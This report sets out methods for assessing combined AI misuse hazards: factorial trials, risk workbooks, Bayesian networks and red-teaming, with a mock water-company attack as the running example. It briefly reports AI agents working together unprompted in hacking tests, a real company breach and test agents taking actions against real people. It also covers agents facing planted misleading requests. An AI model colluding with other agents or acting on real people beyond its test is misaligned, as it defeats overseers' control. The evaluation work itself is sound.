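Cedergreen's review found synergy in only 7% of pesticide pairs, but this doesn't show that AI capabilities seldom strengthen one another. The 7% counts departures from dose addition, which can't be calculated for AI capabilities because they have no common unit. If multiplication is the baseline instead, even the ninefold gain in the water-company plot involves no synergy.

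The causes also differ, because synergy between pesticides depends on their chemistry and on animal metabolism, neither of which affects whether a persuasive model is also a better hacker.

The most important difference is that attackers choose their combinations. People mostly encounter chemical mixtures by accident, so the share of pairs that are synergistic is a reasonable first estimate of the chance of encountering one. An attacker with ten AI tools can try all 45 pairs and keep the best. If each pair had a 7% chance of being unusually dangerous, independently of the others, there would be a 96% chance that at least one was. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) goes further and calls AI a technology that "can misuse itself". For example, during OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026, the agents found their own way of working together.

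Synergy was much more common among antifoulants, which manufacturers may have selected to work well together. This suggests that synergy is more likely when combinations are chosen deliberately, and an attacker has a similar incentive to choose them that way. But even the antifoulant figures can't be used to estimate how common synergy is among AI hazards, because they use the same baseline as the other chemical figures and depend on the same kind of chemistry.

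For the same reasons, the experiments in which harmless doses had a joint effect are not evidence that AI capabilities combine. Only experiments on AI can settle whether they do, and the results so far are mixed.

### Which lessons carry over

The lessons that hold for AI don't require treating a capability as a dose. Some come from the AI literature, and others are inferences from the chemical cases.

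| Lesson for AI | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Separate limits do not cap the total risk | Inference from the arithmetic of mixtures |
| "Below threshold" may mean "not detected" | Asterisk's interview; the parallel with no-effect levels is an inference |
| Group hazards by the harm they cause | Inference from the phthalates |
| Find out who set the default assumptions | Bogen |
| Look for harms that build up slowly | Bogen |
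| Separate estimating a risk from accepting it | Bogen |
| Act on known harms while measurement improves | Bogen; Orben and Matias |
| Have companies share safety data | *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*; its use for combined hazards is an inference |

Sharing data could matter more for assessing combined hazards than for the uses in the blog post. A developer that knows only its own results can't tell whether a rival's model can do the step its own model gets wrong. But chemical companies share toxicity data mainly to avoid repeating animal tests, and a full account of what two models could do together might also help an attacker.

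The crude factor that European scientists proposed for chemical mixtures is a precedent for acting before measurement is perfect. Orben and Matias would lower the standard of evidence researchers need to start testing remedies when a company obstructs independent research. Bogen recalls that the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader feared ever finer measurement of risk would become a permanent excuse for delay. The search for an AI hazard index could also become such an excuse.

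Separating the estimate of a risk from the decision to accept it may be the hardest lesson to apply. Bogen thinks this separation would force governments and businesses to state openly how much risk they are willing to impose on the public. Kaminski's examples suggest that the two are hard to keep separate, because experts often settle policy questions while appearing only to set a number. One example is the factor of 100 that regulators use to convert results from animals to people. In AI, the same company usually chooses which scenarios to study, estimates the risk and decides whether to accept it, so if it never examines an attack that spans three domains, it has accepted that risk without estimating it.

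## How could evaluators test for combined hazards?

Evaluators who test for combined hazards first have to choose which combinations to test. Five threat domains, such as biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, manipulation, autonomy and automated AI research, form 26 combinations of two or more, 10 of which are pairs. No developer will run 26 expensive tests on every new model, and most of the combinations probably don't match any plan an attacker would follow.

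### Cutting the list

Evaluators can shorten the list of combinations by starting from harmful outcomes. Suppose a developer worries about a poisoned water supply, a long regional power cut and an epidemic. Its specialists think the poisoning could involve chemistry, hacking and manipulation, the power cut could involve hacking, manipulation and autonomy, and the epidemic could involve biology and autonomy. Only eight of the 26 combinations fit any of these outcomes. None of the eight includes AI research, because it speeds up progress everywhere instead of supplying a step in an attack.

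A desk check can remove more combinations from the list. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, note that most threat models need several capabilities, and advise evaluators to concentrate on those that remove a bottleneck, handle the hardest part of the work or let attackers operate on a much larger scale. By that reasoning, a combination should stay on the list if the model helps with two steps that attackers find hard, or if its ability in one domain gives them a way round an obstacle in another. If three of the eight combinations qualify, the developer can run a practical test of each and save its largest trial for the one that looks worst.

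*Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistics review, notes that researchers often search only for interactions that involve at least one factor of primary interest. Evaluators who did the same with one primary domain out of five would test 4 pairs instead of 10. But a developer that chose the domain where its model came closest to the threshold might pick biology and never test hacking combined with manipulation.

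A stage that can end testing of a combination should err on the side of caution, as in the tiered assessment of chemicals. In each round, the developer could also test one or two randomly chosen combinations from those it discarded. If some turn out to be dangerous, the method for choosing the shortlist needs revising.

Secrecy can hinder the desk check, because the people who know about hacking may not be allowed to see the biology files. Teams can often compare their assumptions without sharing such files. For example, the cyber team can write that its rating assumes attackers have at most a 10% chance of getting a valid password, and the manipulation team can reply that the model raises that chance to 30%. Both teams then know that the cyber rating is wrong, though neither has explained how to carry out an attack. If even these statements are too sensitive to share, a few people with clearance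 for both domains could make the comparison.

### A harmless task from start to finish

The most direct test has people or AI agents attempt the whole plan with a harmless substitute for the real goal. For the water-company plot, researchers could build a mock company on an isolated network and recruit volunteers to play its staff. Participants would have to get into the network, either directly or through the staff, then find the controls and change the colour of a lamp. A participant might succeed even when using a model that had stayed below the threshold in every separate test.

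Gekker and colleagues recommend that, before building a test, evaluators settle which decision the result will inform, who might attack what, which abilities the attackers would need, and what result would count as dangerous. They want experts to agree on that threshold at the design stage, because a dispute over it does more damage once the results are in.

Some evaluators already test whole sequences within one domain. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses hacking puzzles to assess how far models could help people carry out attacks, and 32 simulated environments to assess whether models could carry them out alone. Results depend heavily on the defences. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), models have completed multistep attacks on test networks that nobody was actively defending, but have not yet completed the entire process against well-defended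 targets. OpenAI's models did, however, break into a real company in July 2026. A test that includes manipulation also needs realistic human defences, and trusting students would be a poor substitute for engineers with security training.

Deciding whether to give the model internet access is harder. Gekker and colleagues point out that a model with access may look up a known solution, while a model without it isn't working under the conditions a real attacker would have. Access can also make the test dangerous, as AISI discovered when its agents took actions against real people. Evaluators can reduce the danger by supplying offline copies of websites, keeping the mock company on separate equipment and letting a person stop any run. In biology, they can use a harmless organism or end the exercise at a written plan. All of these precautions make the test somewhat less realistic.

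Building such a task could take months. If participants fail, the result covers only one plan, and they may have failed because of a quirk of the mock company. If they succeed, the evaluators still don't know which kind of help enabled them to succeed.

### Giving people one aid, both or neither

A factorial trial can separate the contributions of two aids. Researchers randomly assign participants to four groups, which receive neither aid, aid A, aid B or both. In an invented trial of the lamp task, aid A is a model that helps only with writing messages, and aid B is one that helps only with technical steps. The table shows the share of each group that succeeds.

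| | Without aid B | With aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Without aid A | 10% | 30% |
| With aid A | 20% | 50% |

Aid A alone adds 10 percentage points and aid B alone adds 20. If the gains simply added, 40% of the people with both aids would succeed, but 50% do. The interaction is the difference:

50 − 20 − 30 + 10 = 10 percentage points

That looks like synergy, and on an additive scale it is. But aid A doubles the success rate and aid B triples it, so multiplying the gains predicts a sixfold increase, to 60%. On that scale, the two aids together do worse than expected. The same four results give four different comparisons:

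| Rule for combining the gains | Prediction for both aids | Verdict on the actual 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent action | 38% | Synergy |
| Add the percentage points | 40% | Synergy |
| Multiply the odds of success | 49% | Almost no interaction |
| Multiply the success rates | 60% | Antagonism |

The right scale depends on the question. The additive scale is better for estimating how many attacks will succeed. If 1,000 groups of attackers had both aids, there would be 100 more successes than expected from adding the separate gains. The multiplicative scale is better for analyzing the plan as a chain of steps. A fivefold gain, when multiplying the separate gains gives sixfold, may mean that a third step is limiting success. Researchers should publish all four success rates so that readers can make either comparison.

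Medical researchers have argued for decades about how to analyse such trials. The design is attractive because it tests two treatments on the same patients, and researchers often pool the results on the assumption that the treatments don't interact. In the lamp trial, pooling would credit aid A with a 15-point gain, the average of its 10-point gain without aid B and its 20-point gain with it. That figure is too low for users who have aid B and too high for those who don't. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a historical review, traces the bias to a mismatch between the effect researchers want to know and the comparison they make, rather than to a flaw in the trial design.

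Technical help and writing help are also hard to separate in practice. A model that refuses technical questions may still reveal technical information while helping to write a message, and a strict filter may make the model worse at writing.

### Why interactions need large trials

Suppose *N* people divide equally among the four groups, and individual results have the same variance, *σ*², in each. The average result of a group of *N*/4 people then has a variance of 4*σ*²/*N*. The interaction adds and subtracts four of these averages. Their variances add, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows, so

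Variance of the interaction = 4 × 4*σ*²/*N* = 16*σ*²/*N*

The main effect of aid A compares the *N*/2 people who had it with the *N*/2 who didn't:

Variance of the main effect = 2*σ*²/*N* + 2*σ*²/*N* = 4*σ*²/*N*

The interaction therefore has four times the variance. Because variance is inversely proportional to the number of participants, detecting an interaction as large as a main effect takes about four times as many participants as detecting the main effect.

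If success rates matched those in the lamp trial, researchers would need about 560 people for an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 10 percentage points, and about 2,230 to detect an interaction of the same size. Detecting an interaction half as large would take four times as many people. *Analysis and sample-size determination for 2^K audit experiments with binary response* (2025) gives a similar figure for main effects: 691 participants for a 90% chance of detecting 10 points. A factorial trial with 153 people, the size of the novice biology trial described earlier, could measure the interaction only to within about 27 points either way, so an estimate of 10 points would be compatible with anything from strong antagonism to strong synergy.

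A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know how well people do with both aids, and may not need to measure the interaction. A trial with only the 10% and 50% groups could probably detect such a large gap with 40 to 50 people. The other two groups are worth adding if the developer wants to know whether blocking one kind of help would be enough.

Large samples are easier to get when AI agents do the task without people. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) reports 202,290 runs with 16 models. The agents did ordinary jobs in simulated apps, such as changing a user's password, while the researchers introduced up to four everyday problems. These were an instruction from somebody with no authority over the task, a misleading request planted in a record, a request that involved changing an unrelated app, and an error message that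 didn't show whether an action had worked.

A full factorial design, which tests every combination of the four problems, would have needed 16 versions of each task. Lia and Dipta used at most six: one with no problems, one with each problem alone, and one with all four. The average success rate fell from 69.5% with no problems to 31.3% with all of them, a drop of 38.2 points. The drops from each problem alone add up to 67.3 points, so the problems often seem to have caused failures on the same tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 did better with all four problems (56.0%) than with the unauthorised instruction alone (45.6%).

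Up to 18.9% of the failures that the researchers recorded in the combined version appeared in none of the matching single-problem versions. An evaluator who compared only average success rates would have missed this and concluded that the problems merely overlapped. The six-version design can't show which pair of problems caused a new failure, but it can show where a fuller trial would be worthwhile. The study measured how well agents cope with a messy environment, not how much they help attackers, so only its design applies to misuse testing.

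### Risk assessment without participants

Some combinations are too dangerous to test, even with a harmless goal. Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of rare accidents, into a workbook for AI systems. It requires experts and whatever evidence they can find, but no new experiments.

Assessors first choose how detailed the assessment will be. They then work through the AI system's features in four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access and tools, and the parts of society it could harm. They imagine each feature at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. In the water-company case, imagining an AI that is much better at persuasion would quickly lead assessors to the stolen password.

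Next, the assessors write each danger as a chain of events and estimate the chain's likelihood step by step. They place that likelihood in one of nine broad bands, the highest of which runs from one in ten to even odds, and rate the danger's severity on a six-level scale from marginal to globally catastrophic.

In an optional stage, assessors take the features in pairs and ask whether one could enable, strengthen or change the danger from the other. If so, they write a new scenario and rate it. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend drawing on known and imagined threats, since working through every group would take too long. Only the deeper versions of the assessment include the pairwise stage, so a developer who uses a shallower version could complete the workbook without considering combinations systematically.

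The workbook then gives each scenario a risk level from 0 to 9, and the report card shows the highest level as its headline. Using the maximum prevents an average from hiding a severe danger, but it has the same weakness as the largest-ratio rule, because ten scenarios at the highest level would get the same headline as one. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each level of severity and likelihood and can group them by type of social harm, such as the failure of critical infrastructure. A careful reader could estimate a total from these outputs.

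Broad probability bands are a sensible response to criticism about false precision, though they can produce a very wide range. If assessors put each of three steps between 10% and 50%, the chance of the whole plan is between 0.1% and 12.5%. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this because they value breadth over detail, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one.

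A full assessment can take too much work for an urgent decision or a small organisation. Delay is a valid objection when new models appear every few months. A developer can reduce the delay by writing the scenarios and building the stand-in tasks before a model is ready, then updating only the steps that the model changes. It can also release the model to a limited group of customers while slower tests continue.

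### A causal model of cyberattacks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows from each event to those it affects. One event can affect several others, so if a model becomes better at deception, that can increase both the chance of stealing a password and the chance that a victim pays. Both changes then feed into the network's estimate of expected damage. Bayesian networks are therefore well suited to hazards that cross domains, provided that the arrows correctly show which events affect which.

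In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues built networks for nine kinds of attack. They began with combinations of attacker, target and method, then kept those that were historically common, realistic and likely to become easier with AI. For example, they dropped attacks on critical infrastructure by amateur hackers, who generally can't carry them out. This filtering is reasonable for present-day crime but risky for combined hazards, because a new mix of abilities might make such attacks possible. The researchers acknowledge that their method works poorly for entirely new attacks, which have no past frequency to start from.

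For each remaining attack, the researchers estimated the factors behind the yearly damage in a world without useful AI, then asked how these would change as AI solved harder benchmark tasks. For one type of ransomware attack, each expert had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, and then revise them after a group discussion. Nine of the 43 experts approached agreed to take part. For the other eight attacks, the researchers used a language model to simulate five experts.

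The results suggest that the AI available in late 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine cases. For the ransomware attack, which has estimates from both human and simulated experts, the human experts predicted a much larger increase, more than ten times as large in some comparisons. Barrett and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

Evaluators can also use a network to estimate results for the four groups of a factorial trial without recruiting participants. In the water-company example, switching off the model's help with messages cuts the plan's chance of success from 9% to 3%. But this interaction comes from the network builder's assumption that the steps' probabilities of success multiply. Because the network's results follow from that assumption, they can't show whether it is wrong, as a trial could.

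A precise estimate can rest on rough inputs. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) adds up the extra harm that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview could enable through several kinds of cyberattack, for a total of $67.90 billion. One success rate in the analysis comes from six successes in ten attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the last two digits of the total mean very little. The main conclusion, that the harm exceeds the analysis's legal benchmark of $1 billion, is more reliable because it would hold even if the estimate were 60 times too high.

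Adding detail to the network doesn't necessarily help. A yes-or-no event that depends on five other yes-or-no events needs 32 probabilities (2^5), and experts may have no good basis for most of them. Participants in a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues expected to need several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all show the same safeguard reducing it most, a developer can still prioritize that safeguard.

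### Attacks without a script

The other methods work best when someone has already thought of the combination. In open-ended red-teaming, experts play the attacker and look for routes that nobody has listed. The team might include a hacker, a chemist, a fraud investigator and an engineer who has worked for a water company. The evaluators would give the team the model, a harmless version of the outcome and the results from every domain, including scores well below the thresholds. Any route the team found could become a scenario in a risk assessment or the basis of a stand-in task.

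*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates frameworks partly on whether they include a procedure for finding new risk domains, or new dangers within known ones, before release. One developer's framework scored 0% on this criterion because it mentioned no such procedure.

Failing to find a combined hazard is weak evidence of safety, just as failing to bring out a single ability is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

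To estimate how many routes a search has missed, evaluators could borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one team finds 12 routes and another finds 10, of which 6 are the same. The second team has found half of the first team's routes. If it has also found half of all routes, its 10 routes imply a total of about 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 remain. This assumes that the teams search independently and that all routes are equally easy to find. If both teams lack a chemist, they will miss the same routes and the estimate will be too low.

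Secrecy causes the most trouble for mixed teams, because their members need to exchange details. A developer may have to use a small group with government clearance, working on premises where they can share what they find. That limits who can take part, and a team with similar careers is less likely to think of something unusual.

### What an overall risk determination could contain

To make the overall judgement that the European code requires, a developer could start with an outcome, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage within a year of release, and list every pathway to it once. The figures in this table are invented.

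| Pathway | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapon | 0.3% | 0.05–1% |
| Cyberattack without manipulation | 0.4% | 0.1–1.5% |
| Cyberattack with manipulation | 0.4% | 0.1–2% |
| Loss of control | 0.2% | 0.02–2% |
| Total | 1.3% | 0.3–6.5% |

If the developer's limit is 0.5% for each pathway and 1% overall, the model exceeds the overall limit even though every pathway passes. Adding the lowest estimates gives the bottom of the range for the total, and adding the highest gives the top. This range is probably too wide unless the errors share a cause. Before seeing the results, the developer should decide whether the central estimate or the top of the range has to meet the limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest that enforcing a threshold may require upper estimates, while more modest estimates can be enough to choose between safeguards.

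A total is of little use without the reasoning behind it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how safety engineers usually identify, assess, control and monitor hazards, set an acceptable level of risk, and record this work in an argument that justifies the result. For combined hazards, the record should also list the combinations that evaluators considered, how they tested each one and why they dropped the rest. Outside reviewers could then challenge an omission, which they can't do if the report includes only the combinations evaluators chose to study.

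The record should state what each domain's rating assumes about the other domains, so that the manipulation team knows when a new result could overturn the cyber rating. If one refusal system protects against three kinds of misuse, the record should also estimate how its failure would affect all three.

In their workbook, Wisakanto and colleagues already ask assessors to record their evidence, their uncertainties and how far the answer would change if a key assumption were wrong. Assessors making an overall determination could use this information to identify the assumption most likely to reverse the decision. In the table, cutting the risk from cyberattack with manipulation to 0.1% would lower the central estimate to 1.0%, which is the limit, so the developer would have a strong reason to check the figure for that combination first.

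Finally, the document should name the person who accepted the risk, record any dissenting opinions and set a date when the decision expires. It should also list events that would reopen the decision sooner, such as a higher manipulation score, a newly discovered way past the safeguards or another company's release of a tool that supplies a missing step.
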